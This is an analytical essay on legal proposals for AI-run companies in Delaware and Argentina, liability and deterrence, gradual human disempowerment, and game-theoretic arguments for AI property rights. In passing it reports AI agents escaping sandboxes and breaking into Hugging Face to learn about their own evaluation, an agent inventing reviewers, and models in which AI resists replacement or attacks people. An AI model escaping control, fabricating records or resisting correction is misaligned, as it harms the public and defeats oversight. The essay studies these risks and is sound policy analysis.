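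Hoffman's objection is hard to answer with the evidence so far. Every business in Andon Labs' trials was able to operate with an ordinary company behind it. They struggled because of unsuitable orders, forgotten policies and a lack of customers, none of which a new type of company would have fixed. An AIC would give owners more certainty about liability, but the public benefits only if owners use that certainty to try something worthwhile that they would otherwise have avoided. Frank Burns, a state representative, expects owners to use riskier AI models instead.

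The draft leaves much of this to the committee's judgement. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, chuckled, said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do that. Stephanie Hansen, a state senator, had welcomed the sandbox in an official Delaware News release because it would put Delaware ahead of other states. She later told WHYY that the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, answered that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas a regulatory sandbox is a set of rules. He is right about the difference, but supervisors can suspend an AIC in time only if its agent can't get round the technical controls.

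### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to allow AI-run companies without a trial period. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law. According to El Cronista, current Argentine law does not provide for companies without people, and most types of company need at least two members.

The bill introduces two new types of company. La Nación describes the first, the automated company, as one that uses algorithms or AI agents to pursue its purpose and has no employees. It must declare the automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. The second is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs on code recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Both types could settle internal disputes under foreign law or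 in international arbitration, so these disputes might never reach an Argentine court.

Argentina's draft company law still requires human involvement, although President Javier Milei's government speaks of a "non-human corporation", with or without human shareholders. The preliminary draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a lawful activity and share its profits and losses. These persons could themselves be companies, but a human would have to set up the first one. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites legal analyses that found further human roles even in the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). It needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations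 at formation, and a human compliance officer where rules against money laundering apply.

These people matter less than they may appear to. The promoter is liable only for obligations from the founding stage, so someone the DAO harms three years later may get nothing from him. A representative who signs whatever the code produces has formal authority but little effective control, like the pump maker's overloaded head of purchasing.

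Argentina's government hopes to repeat Ireland's success in attracting foreign companies. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister in charge, imagines 50 million AI agents producing for the world alongside 50 million Argentines, and paying taxes in Argentina. His ministry points out that Irish GDP jumped by 26% around 2015, when Apple moved intellectual property there. The jump was largely an accounting effect, which suggests that Argentina could gain tax revenue without gaining much else.

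Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper a few days later. Harari had warned in January that governments might one day give AI models legal personality, and according to La Nación (2026) he was astonished that the day came only four months later. He argued that the plan would leave nobody clearly accountable for a company's decisions and would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system. Milei had compared his reform to the Dutch East India Company. Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia there and ruled the region from it as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied on social media that regulators would find it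 easier to deal with a named company than with software that nobody answers for.

Neither of the critics' comparisons quite works. The Dutch East India Company had human directors, who did not prevent the burning of Jayakarta. Suleyman's laptop comparison is irrelevant if only the company gets legal personality, since a company that owns only a car park has it too, and this gives the car park no rights. Harari's concern about accountability is stronger. The writer Joan Cwaik told La Nación that if an algorithm causes harm and only the algorithm's company pays, the chain of responsibility no longer reaches a person.

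Milei's answer also requires information that the bill may not make companies disclose. His ministry promises that companies will have to disclose their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own them, but critics say the bill contains no such duty. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its listed subjects include the identification of real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for third parties.

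The government's bill was still in committee in early July 2026. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that the minister defended it before Senate committees on 24 June and that the debate was to continue the following week. The minister told the committees there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe.

### Finding out which agent did it

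A court cannot decide who should pay for harm caused by an AI agent until someone establishes whose agent it was. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider this the central problem. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run.

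Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an agent's actions to a human or company that a court can pursue, such as the user or the developer. If an agent empties a pump maker's bank account, thin identity means knowing who sent it. Thick identity means knowing which AI system, or which group of cooperating systems, was pursuing the goal that led to the harm. Thick identity is harder to establish, because a single task may involve dozens of copies and several different models, some of which run for only a few seconds. They want it because they hope to deter the agents themselves, and penalising one developer's model does not deter another's.

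Their solution depends on what they call the resource constraint thesis, that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal. In their scheme the government gives each A-corp a secure digital key, which an agent needs to prove that it belongs to the company and to use the company's money. Since a court can seize these assets, the agent in charge has a reason to avoid unlawful conduct and to be careful about which other agents it lets use the key, because a reckless one could lose the company all its assets. A-corps whose agents had conflicting goals would run out of money and disappear, leaving those whose agents shared stable goals. A court could then treat each surviving A-corp as a single actor.

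Selection through failure weeds out A-corps whose agents get in each other's way, but an A-corp whose agents all agree to defraud customers would survive until someone caught it. The scheme also works only on agents with something to lose. The 700 agents that helped to break into Hugging Face in July had no company, no assets and no customers who could have asked for a key. Arbel and his co-authors expect most businesses to insist on dealing with registered A-corps. That would help with trade but not against intruders. Their case for registration is more convincing than their case for deterrence, because a public register of owners and assets helps victims whether or not it influences the agents. They say Argentina's bill lacks such a register.

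Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a three-tier register of AI agents instead of relying on a single new type of company. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes, and offers legal protections as an incentive to register. The full tier requires a surety bond, under which a third party promises to pay if the agent's operator doesn't, and a contract, readable by both people and software, that sets out how to resolve disputes. An agent that answers invoice queries might need only the basic tier, while one that moves millions of dollars would need the full tier. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents. But voluntary registration mostly attracts operators who intend to follow the rules, so the most harmful agents may be the least likely to be registered.

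### Who pays for $10 million of harm

Suppose an AI-run company schedules maintenance for industrial boilers and has $1 million in capital. Its agent wrongly records a safety valve as checked, and the boiler explodes, causing $10 million of damage to the neighbours. If the company has no other debts, the neighbours receive its $1 million and bear the remaining $9 million. They never dealt with the company, so a disclosure to its customers would not have helped them.

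The same problem arose before AI, when a New York taxi owner in the 1960s divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. The pedestrian could also sue the driver. An AI manager has no savings or house, so victims have one fewer defendant, though few human managers could pay $9 million.

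Limited liability also affects how careful an owner is. Suppose the explosion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a second sensor costing $25,000 a year would cut that to 0.4%. The sensor would prevent an average of $60,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But an owner who can lose only $1 million would save just $6,000 a year on average, and so does better without it. The table shows how four rules would change the victims' loss and the owner's incentive to buy the sensor. All figures are invented.

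| Rule | Victims receive | Victims lose | Yearly value of the sensor to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability only | $1 million | $9 million | $6,000 |
| Minimum capital of $3 million | $3 million | $7 million | $18,000 |
| Compulsory insurance that pays up to $5 million | $6 million | $4 million | $6,000 plus any cut in the premium |
| Guarantee by a parent company that has $4 million | $5 million | $5 million | $30,000 |
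| Unlimited liability of an owner with $2 million of her own | $3 million | $7 million | $18,000 |

Only the parent company would be certain to buy the sensor. Even unlimited liability, which seems the harshest rule, protects victims only up to the value of the owner's assets, so a parent that is itself a shell company with no assets can guarantee nothing. Such rules would also deter some useful businesses, especially small ones.

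Minimum capital is expensive because the money has to sit idle. To cover the whole loss, the company would have to hold an extra $9 million. If that money could earn 5% more elsewhere, holding it would cost $450,000 a year. An insurer covering the same $9 million would pay out $90,000 a year on average, so insurance would be much cheaper even if the premium were twice that, $180,000. Insurance could also make up for the owner's weak incentive to install the sensor, if the insurer checks for it and lowers the premium by at least $19,000.

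But companies may not find an insurer. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA* reports that 2,369 filings to exclude generative AI from insurance policies were in force across 49 US states by mid-2026. This is a count of filings, not policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses lack cover. The risk of shared errors gives insurers another reason to be reluctant to offer cover.

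Delaware's draft combines several of these rules. It makes insurance optional and leaves the minimum capital to the Secretary of State, without giving a figure. The AIC must also have enough capital for its line of business, so the neighbours could argue that $1 million was never enough for boilers. If they won that argument, the member would lose her protection against claims that the company was only her instrument or agent.

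Another provision could cover the whole loss. The member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by a minimum amount. After the explosion, the boiler company owes $10 million and has $1 million. If the minimum were $500,000, the member would have to pay in at least $9.5 million, and the draft lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, this provision would compensate the neighbours in full if the member had the money. But the draft also states that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because she is the member. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and its decision would determine whether Comer and Baker are right about the shield. Legislators could resolve the conflict by adding a sentence to the draft before they vote.

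### Whether a fine can deter an AI manager

The victims would be better off still if the agent had never falsified or botched the record. Fines are supposed to make such conduct unprofitable. Suppose that faking inspections would earn the boiler company $400,000, with a 10% chance that an inspector finds out and imposes a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so faking is unprofitable. But a company with $1 million can't pay $5 million. It can lose at most that $1 million plus the $400,000 it earned by faking, so its expected loss is only $140,000. Faking is then profitable, and would still be profitable if the fine were $50 million.

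A human manager may avoid misconduct for fear of going to prison or never getting another job, or because they think it wrong. Fasken notes that critics of the AIC consider such personal consequences important in keeping companies honest. None of these restraints applies to software in the same way, so an AI-run company with little capital is harder to deter than a human-run company with the same balance sheet.

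A well-funded company can pay a fine, but the fine influences an AI manager only if the manager foresees it and has been trained or instructed to take the company's losses into account. The score in Andon Labs' vending simulation, for example, gave agents no reason to avoid fixing prices. The threat of a fine also doesn't prevent mistakes made in ignorance of the law, such as Claudius's onion contract. In the simulated markets that Asaria and colleagues mention, enforced rules did curb collusion, while written instructions did not. But those agents met the consequences quickly, whereas a lawsuit may take three years, by which time the company could be using another model.

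Dissolving a company is a weak threat when an AI model manages it. The same model may be managing a thousand other companies, and dissolving one doesn't change how it runs the rest unless its developer retrains it or their owners change its instructions. Penalties would therefore be more effective if they reached the model's developer and the owner who chose it, since both can change how it behaves.

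Under Delaware's draft, the log could expose the member to personal liability. She may read any of the AIC's records, and she loses her liability shield if she allowed business outside the AIC's stated purpose that she should have known about. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, asks whether the log might therefore become the evidence that defeats the shield. A log written by the agent could also be false, like the price reviewers that one of Andon Labs' agents invented, so it would be better for the company that supplies the computing power to keep the log. Even if the log were accurate, the member would have to read enough of it to notice when the agent strayed, which is much of the supervision that an AI manager was supposed to spare her.

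## Arguments for and against letting the transfer proceed

A court can order the owner of an AI-run company to pay for damage such as a boiler explosion, but there is no one to hold liable if thousands of such companies obey the law and people still lose their say over the economy and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen just because organisations keep replacing people with AI when it is profitable, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in ability.

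### How people could lose influence

People control institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour has received about 60% of output for over a century. Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, which most of them earn by working. States needed educated workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey. Ideas need audiences, and beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. The economic figures are solid, but the history is less settled, because rulers have often used force to get obedient workers and soldiers.

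AI would then remove institutions' need for people to do the work. So far software has done this only for particular jobs, such as issuing speeding fines, and the claim that AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people is a forecast. Workers might get little warning. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last. Expectations could also do damage early. Students who think AI will soon translate everything won't study translation, so there will be fewer human translators even if those students are wrong.

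As institutions come to need people less, people's deliberate control over them weakens too. A strike achieves nothing at a company without workers, and a boycott achieves little if consumers have no money to withhold. Elections would continue, but ministers might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the current law is. Automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew, and automated police would not refuse an order for reasons of conscience. The evidence for this step is an analogy with rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

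AI might also be more effective than people at pursuing the bad incentives that institutions already have. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) gives early examples. On the app ShiftKey, nurses compete for hospital shifts by offering to work for less. In a study of the delivery service Instacart, 40 volunteers ordered the same items from the same shops at the same time and got different prices. Instacart described the price differences as short, randomised tests. People at these companies chose the incentive, but only software could apply it to each worker or customer separately.

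Kulveit and colleagues also expect the economy, the state and culture to weaken one another. Tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes, and AI-run companies could do the same to protect their freedom to replace people. A remedy in one area could cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Individual effects like these have precedents, but nobody has yet observed all three systems repeatedly weakening one another in this way.

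The last step is the most speculative. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and extinction becomes possible. In 2024, Critch, whose production web describes a similar process, gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives no figure and stresses how uncertain all these scenarios are.

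### Whether ownership, votes and advice would protect people

AI could do all the work while people still owned the companies and elected the government. A shareholder who doesn't know how her company makes bearings still receives her dividend, and she has a strong reason to vote against a change that would take away her control. Critics who reason this way worry more about a few people gaining far too much power than about everybody losing it.

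Ownership protects people only in proportion to what they own. Suppose AI doubles output while wages fall from 60% of output to nothing, and everyone's share of the capital stays the same. Income from capital would rise fivefold, from 40% of the old output to 200%. A hypothetical household with $45,000 in wages and $5,000 from savings would see its income fall from $50,000 to $25,000, while an investor who used to receive $500,000 would get $2.5 million. Votes are spread more evenly than shares, and voters could correct this through taxes, but the household would then depend on the state.

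Formal control may also be hard to use. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which directors overrule their company's AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who favour the transfer point out that industrial growth made most other people better off and did not necessarily ruin the landowners.

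Citizens could also use AI to defend themselves. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, a union or a member of parliament could ask one who would gain from a new law and how to stop it. Anyone who stood to lose power would have a selfish reason to ask. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they don't think it is enough for each system to serve its user. A company that tells its AI to win by any means may beat one that also tells its AI to keep people in charge. People may also ignore good advice. A head of purchasing may choose software for this year's savings even after learning that in five years nobody on her staff will be able to buy without it. And citizens would need AI advisers about as capable as those that governments and large companies use.

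Societies already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Affection, law and votes protect them, and AI doesn't automatically remove any of these. This is good evidence that institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing their work. It doesn't show that those reasons would be enough on their own, because pensioners live in states that still need the work of their children and neighbours.

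The record of resource-rich states is mixed too. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Botswana depends heavily on diamonds, but it has held regular elections since independence, and voters removed the governing party in 2024. In Equatorial Guinea, one president has ruled since 1979, and most people have gained little from the oil. Much seems to depend on what institutions a country has when it starts earning money from its resources. But Norway still taxes wages and staffs its ministries and army with Norwegians, so it doesn't show what a government would do if it didn't need its citizens' taxes or work.

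Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, and their expectations affect what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widely believed warning about AI could instead prevent what it predicts. Some people are already resisting. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions a day of protest against data centres in July 2026 that reached 42 US states. Jedlička does not promise that resistance will end well, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

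Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice the transfer and stop it. They answer that people would have to succeed in the economy, politics and culture at once, against companies whose growing wealth gives them influence over all three. Jedlička's criticism still weakens any claim that the transfer is the default outcome, since people have repeatedly organised against new technologies in the past.

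### The cost of keeping functions with people

Slow and unfair human institutions also harm people, such as the Dutch student who got a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes. Delay harms far more people than open prejudice, but governments seldom hold inquiries into it. Suppose 60,000 people who are entitled to a disability benefit of €800 a month apply each year, and the office takes six months to decide. While they wait, they go without €288 million in total. If software decided in a day but wrongly refused an extra 1% of them, 600 people would lose about €5.8 million in the first year. The office can pay arrears to people who waited, but that can't undo an eviction. The office could also use part of the savings from automation to pay staff to hear the 600 appeals.

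Even Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and better services. Albania's experience suggests that some corruption would remain, because whoever configures the software can take bribes. Replacing 1,000 corruptible clerks with ten corruptible administrators could still help, since auditors can watch ten people closely, though each administrator would control far more money.

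Faster science could matter more than either. A treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year saves 50,000 more if it arrives five years sooner. The real gain would be smaller, because clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a promising drug. But anyone who wants to delay AI research has to count 10,000 deaths for each year the delay postpones such a treatment.

The welfare case is most convincing where present institutions are worst. A farmer whose land dispute has spent ten years in a corrupt court has little influence to lose. However, a state that can't stop its judges from taking bribes will probably struggle to control the company that supplies the AI to replace them.

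A more radical argument is that people don't need to stay in charge. 80,000 Hours mentions futures in which benevolent AI systems manage society and people flourish, or in which humanity willingly leaves the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether such systems would have experiences. If they did, their welfare would also count, but otherwise a world that belonged to them might contain almost nothing of value.

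Most of the advantages don't require people to give up control. A benefits office already works faster at stage 3, when it still has staff who could take the work back. Going on to stage 5 would mainly save the cost of employing those staff.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes bringing AI systems into the economy for a different reason, to prevent a violent conflict. Salib and Goldstein also helped develop the idea of the A-corp, which humans would own, but under this proposal the AI systems themselves would hold rights. It concerns future systems that are roughly as capable as people and pursue goals their owners don't share.

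Under present law, an AI system is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and government would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between AI and people. Each can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to AI and the second is the payoff to people.

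| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and AI get the highest combined payoff, 6,000, if neither attacks. But if people ignore AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. People face the same choice, so both attack and the total falls to 2,000. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two companies that drop their directors' reviews.

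Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, every attack destroys some, attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different assumptions would produce different games, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other.

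Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A simple right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. Under that right, people would exploit AI instead of destroying it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. AI prefers this to attacking, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer it to ignoring AI, which would bring them 3,000. Such a split is possible only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, so no split works if a one-sided victory is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. AI would also have reason to doubt the promise not to delete it, since everything the right gives AI is taken from people.

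Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Trade leaves both sides better off, so both have a reason to continue it. People might supply computing power in return for the cure for a disease. Suppose each year of trade is worth 150 to each side (an invented figure), and both discount the future at 5% a year. All future trade is then worth 150 ÷ 0.05 = 3,000 today. This raises the value of peace to 6,000 for each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Peace still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

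The weakest assumption is that people will continue to have something worth buying. If trade were worth only 50 a year, peace would be worth 4,000 and attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI were better at all of it. Suppose an AI system earns €1,000 an hour in research and could instead check ten deliveries in that hour. Each check would cost it €100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person €15 to do the check. But this works only while AI time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy for €50 an hour, a check costs €5, and nobody will pay a person more than that. Trade would continue, but it might be worth too little to prevent an attack or to give the person enough to live on.

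There are also conflicts that trade might not prevent. Salib and Goldstein restrict their model to AI systems of moderate power, because a system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people. Trade also can't help when AI systems want something nobody will sell. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted information about their own evaluation, which no honest evaluator would have sold them.

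The proposal also conflicts with a possible remedy listed by Kulveit and colleagues, which is to limit AI ownership of assets. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. After about 70 years, AI systems would own half of all wealth without breaking any contracts. So rights that reduce the risk of a sudden conflict could also make people more likely to lose influence gradually.

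### What each policy would prevent and cost

People who welcome AI-run companies mostly want to permit and register them, as Delaware and Argentina are considering. People who fear the transfer propose to keep humans in certain roles, slow the technology down or ban some companies. An organisation could also automate a function while keeping the ability to return it to humans.

| Policy | What it would prevent | What it would cost |
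|---|---|---|
| Permit and register | Harm by companies whose owners nobody can trace | Little money, but functions would move sooner |
| Keep people in named roles | Decisions for which nobody answers | Salaries and delay, even where the person adds nothing |
| Keep the ability to take a function back | Dependence that nobody can end | Reserve staff, records and regular practice |
| Slow automated AI development | Change too fast for institutions to adapt to | Later benefits, and inspections of every leading developer |
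| Ban fully autonomous corporations internationally | Companies that no person directs | Cheap services from such companies, and enforcement across borders |

Registration would help the victims of a particular company, but gradual disempowerment could continue even if every company were properly registered. Davis would go further and have company law require transparency about owners and directors, so that non-human entities could not own businesses. Kulveit and colleagues suggest legally requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but warn that companies will try harder to get round such a rule the more it costs them. A country that adopts strict rules alone may also fall behind others, so Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

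Keeping the ability to take a function back can be fairly cheap. Suppose the pump maker's eight buyers cost €480,000 a year and an AI service would do their work for €80,000. If the company keeps two buyers and has them place some orders by hand to stay in practice, it spends €120,000 of the €400,000 it would otherwise save. With sales of €20 million, that is 0.6% of revenue. A company with thin margins might still lose orders to a rival that kept no buyers, so a legislature that wants to protect an essential function would have to require every supplier to keep some staff who can do the work. Regulators would also need to know when dependence is growing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

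In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As the Center for AI Safety explains, a company or country that slowed down alone would lose ground, so each has to be able to verify that the others are keeping to an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that slower development might give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog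 TheZvi, argues that governments and companies will act too late, or by much worse means, unless they prepare.

A slowdown would give legislatures and courts time to adapt, but it would not stop organisations from handing functions to the AI systems they already have. The software company that let AI take over much of its code review did so with existing tools. A slowdown could also protect the leading developers if it held their rivals back more, so the inspectors would have to be independent of the industry.

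Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has raised the idea of an international ban on fully autonomous corporations. Harari has called for a global ban on legal personality for AI. The newsletter Future of Citizenship largely agrees with him but says global bans are hard to achieve. Countries that compete for company fees, as American states do, would have a reason to stay out of such a ban. A few large markets could still do a lot to discourage such companies if their courts refused to enforce contracts with them, because a company that can't collect what it is owed in the United States or Europe has much less reason to exist.

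Legislators would also have to define "fully autonomous". If one human director is enough to escape the ban, companies will hire one. If the director must make the main decisions, inspectors will have to find out who made them, which is difficult even in an ordinary firm. A ban on new kinds of company also would not cover existing companies, which could hand nearly all their functions to AI while keeping their human boards.
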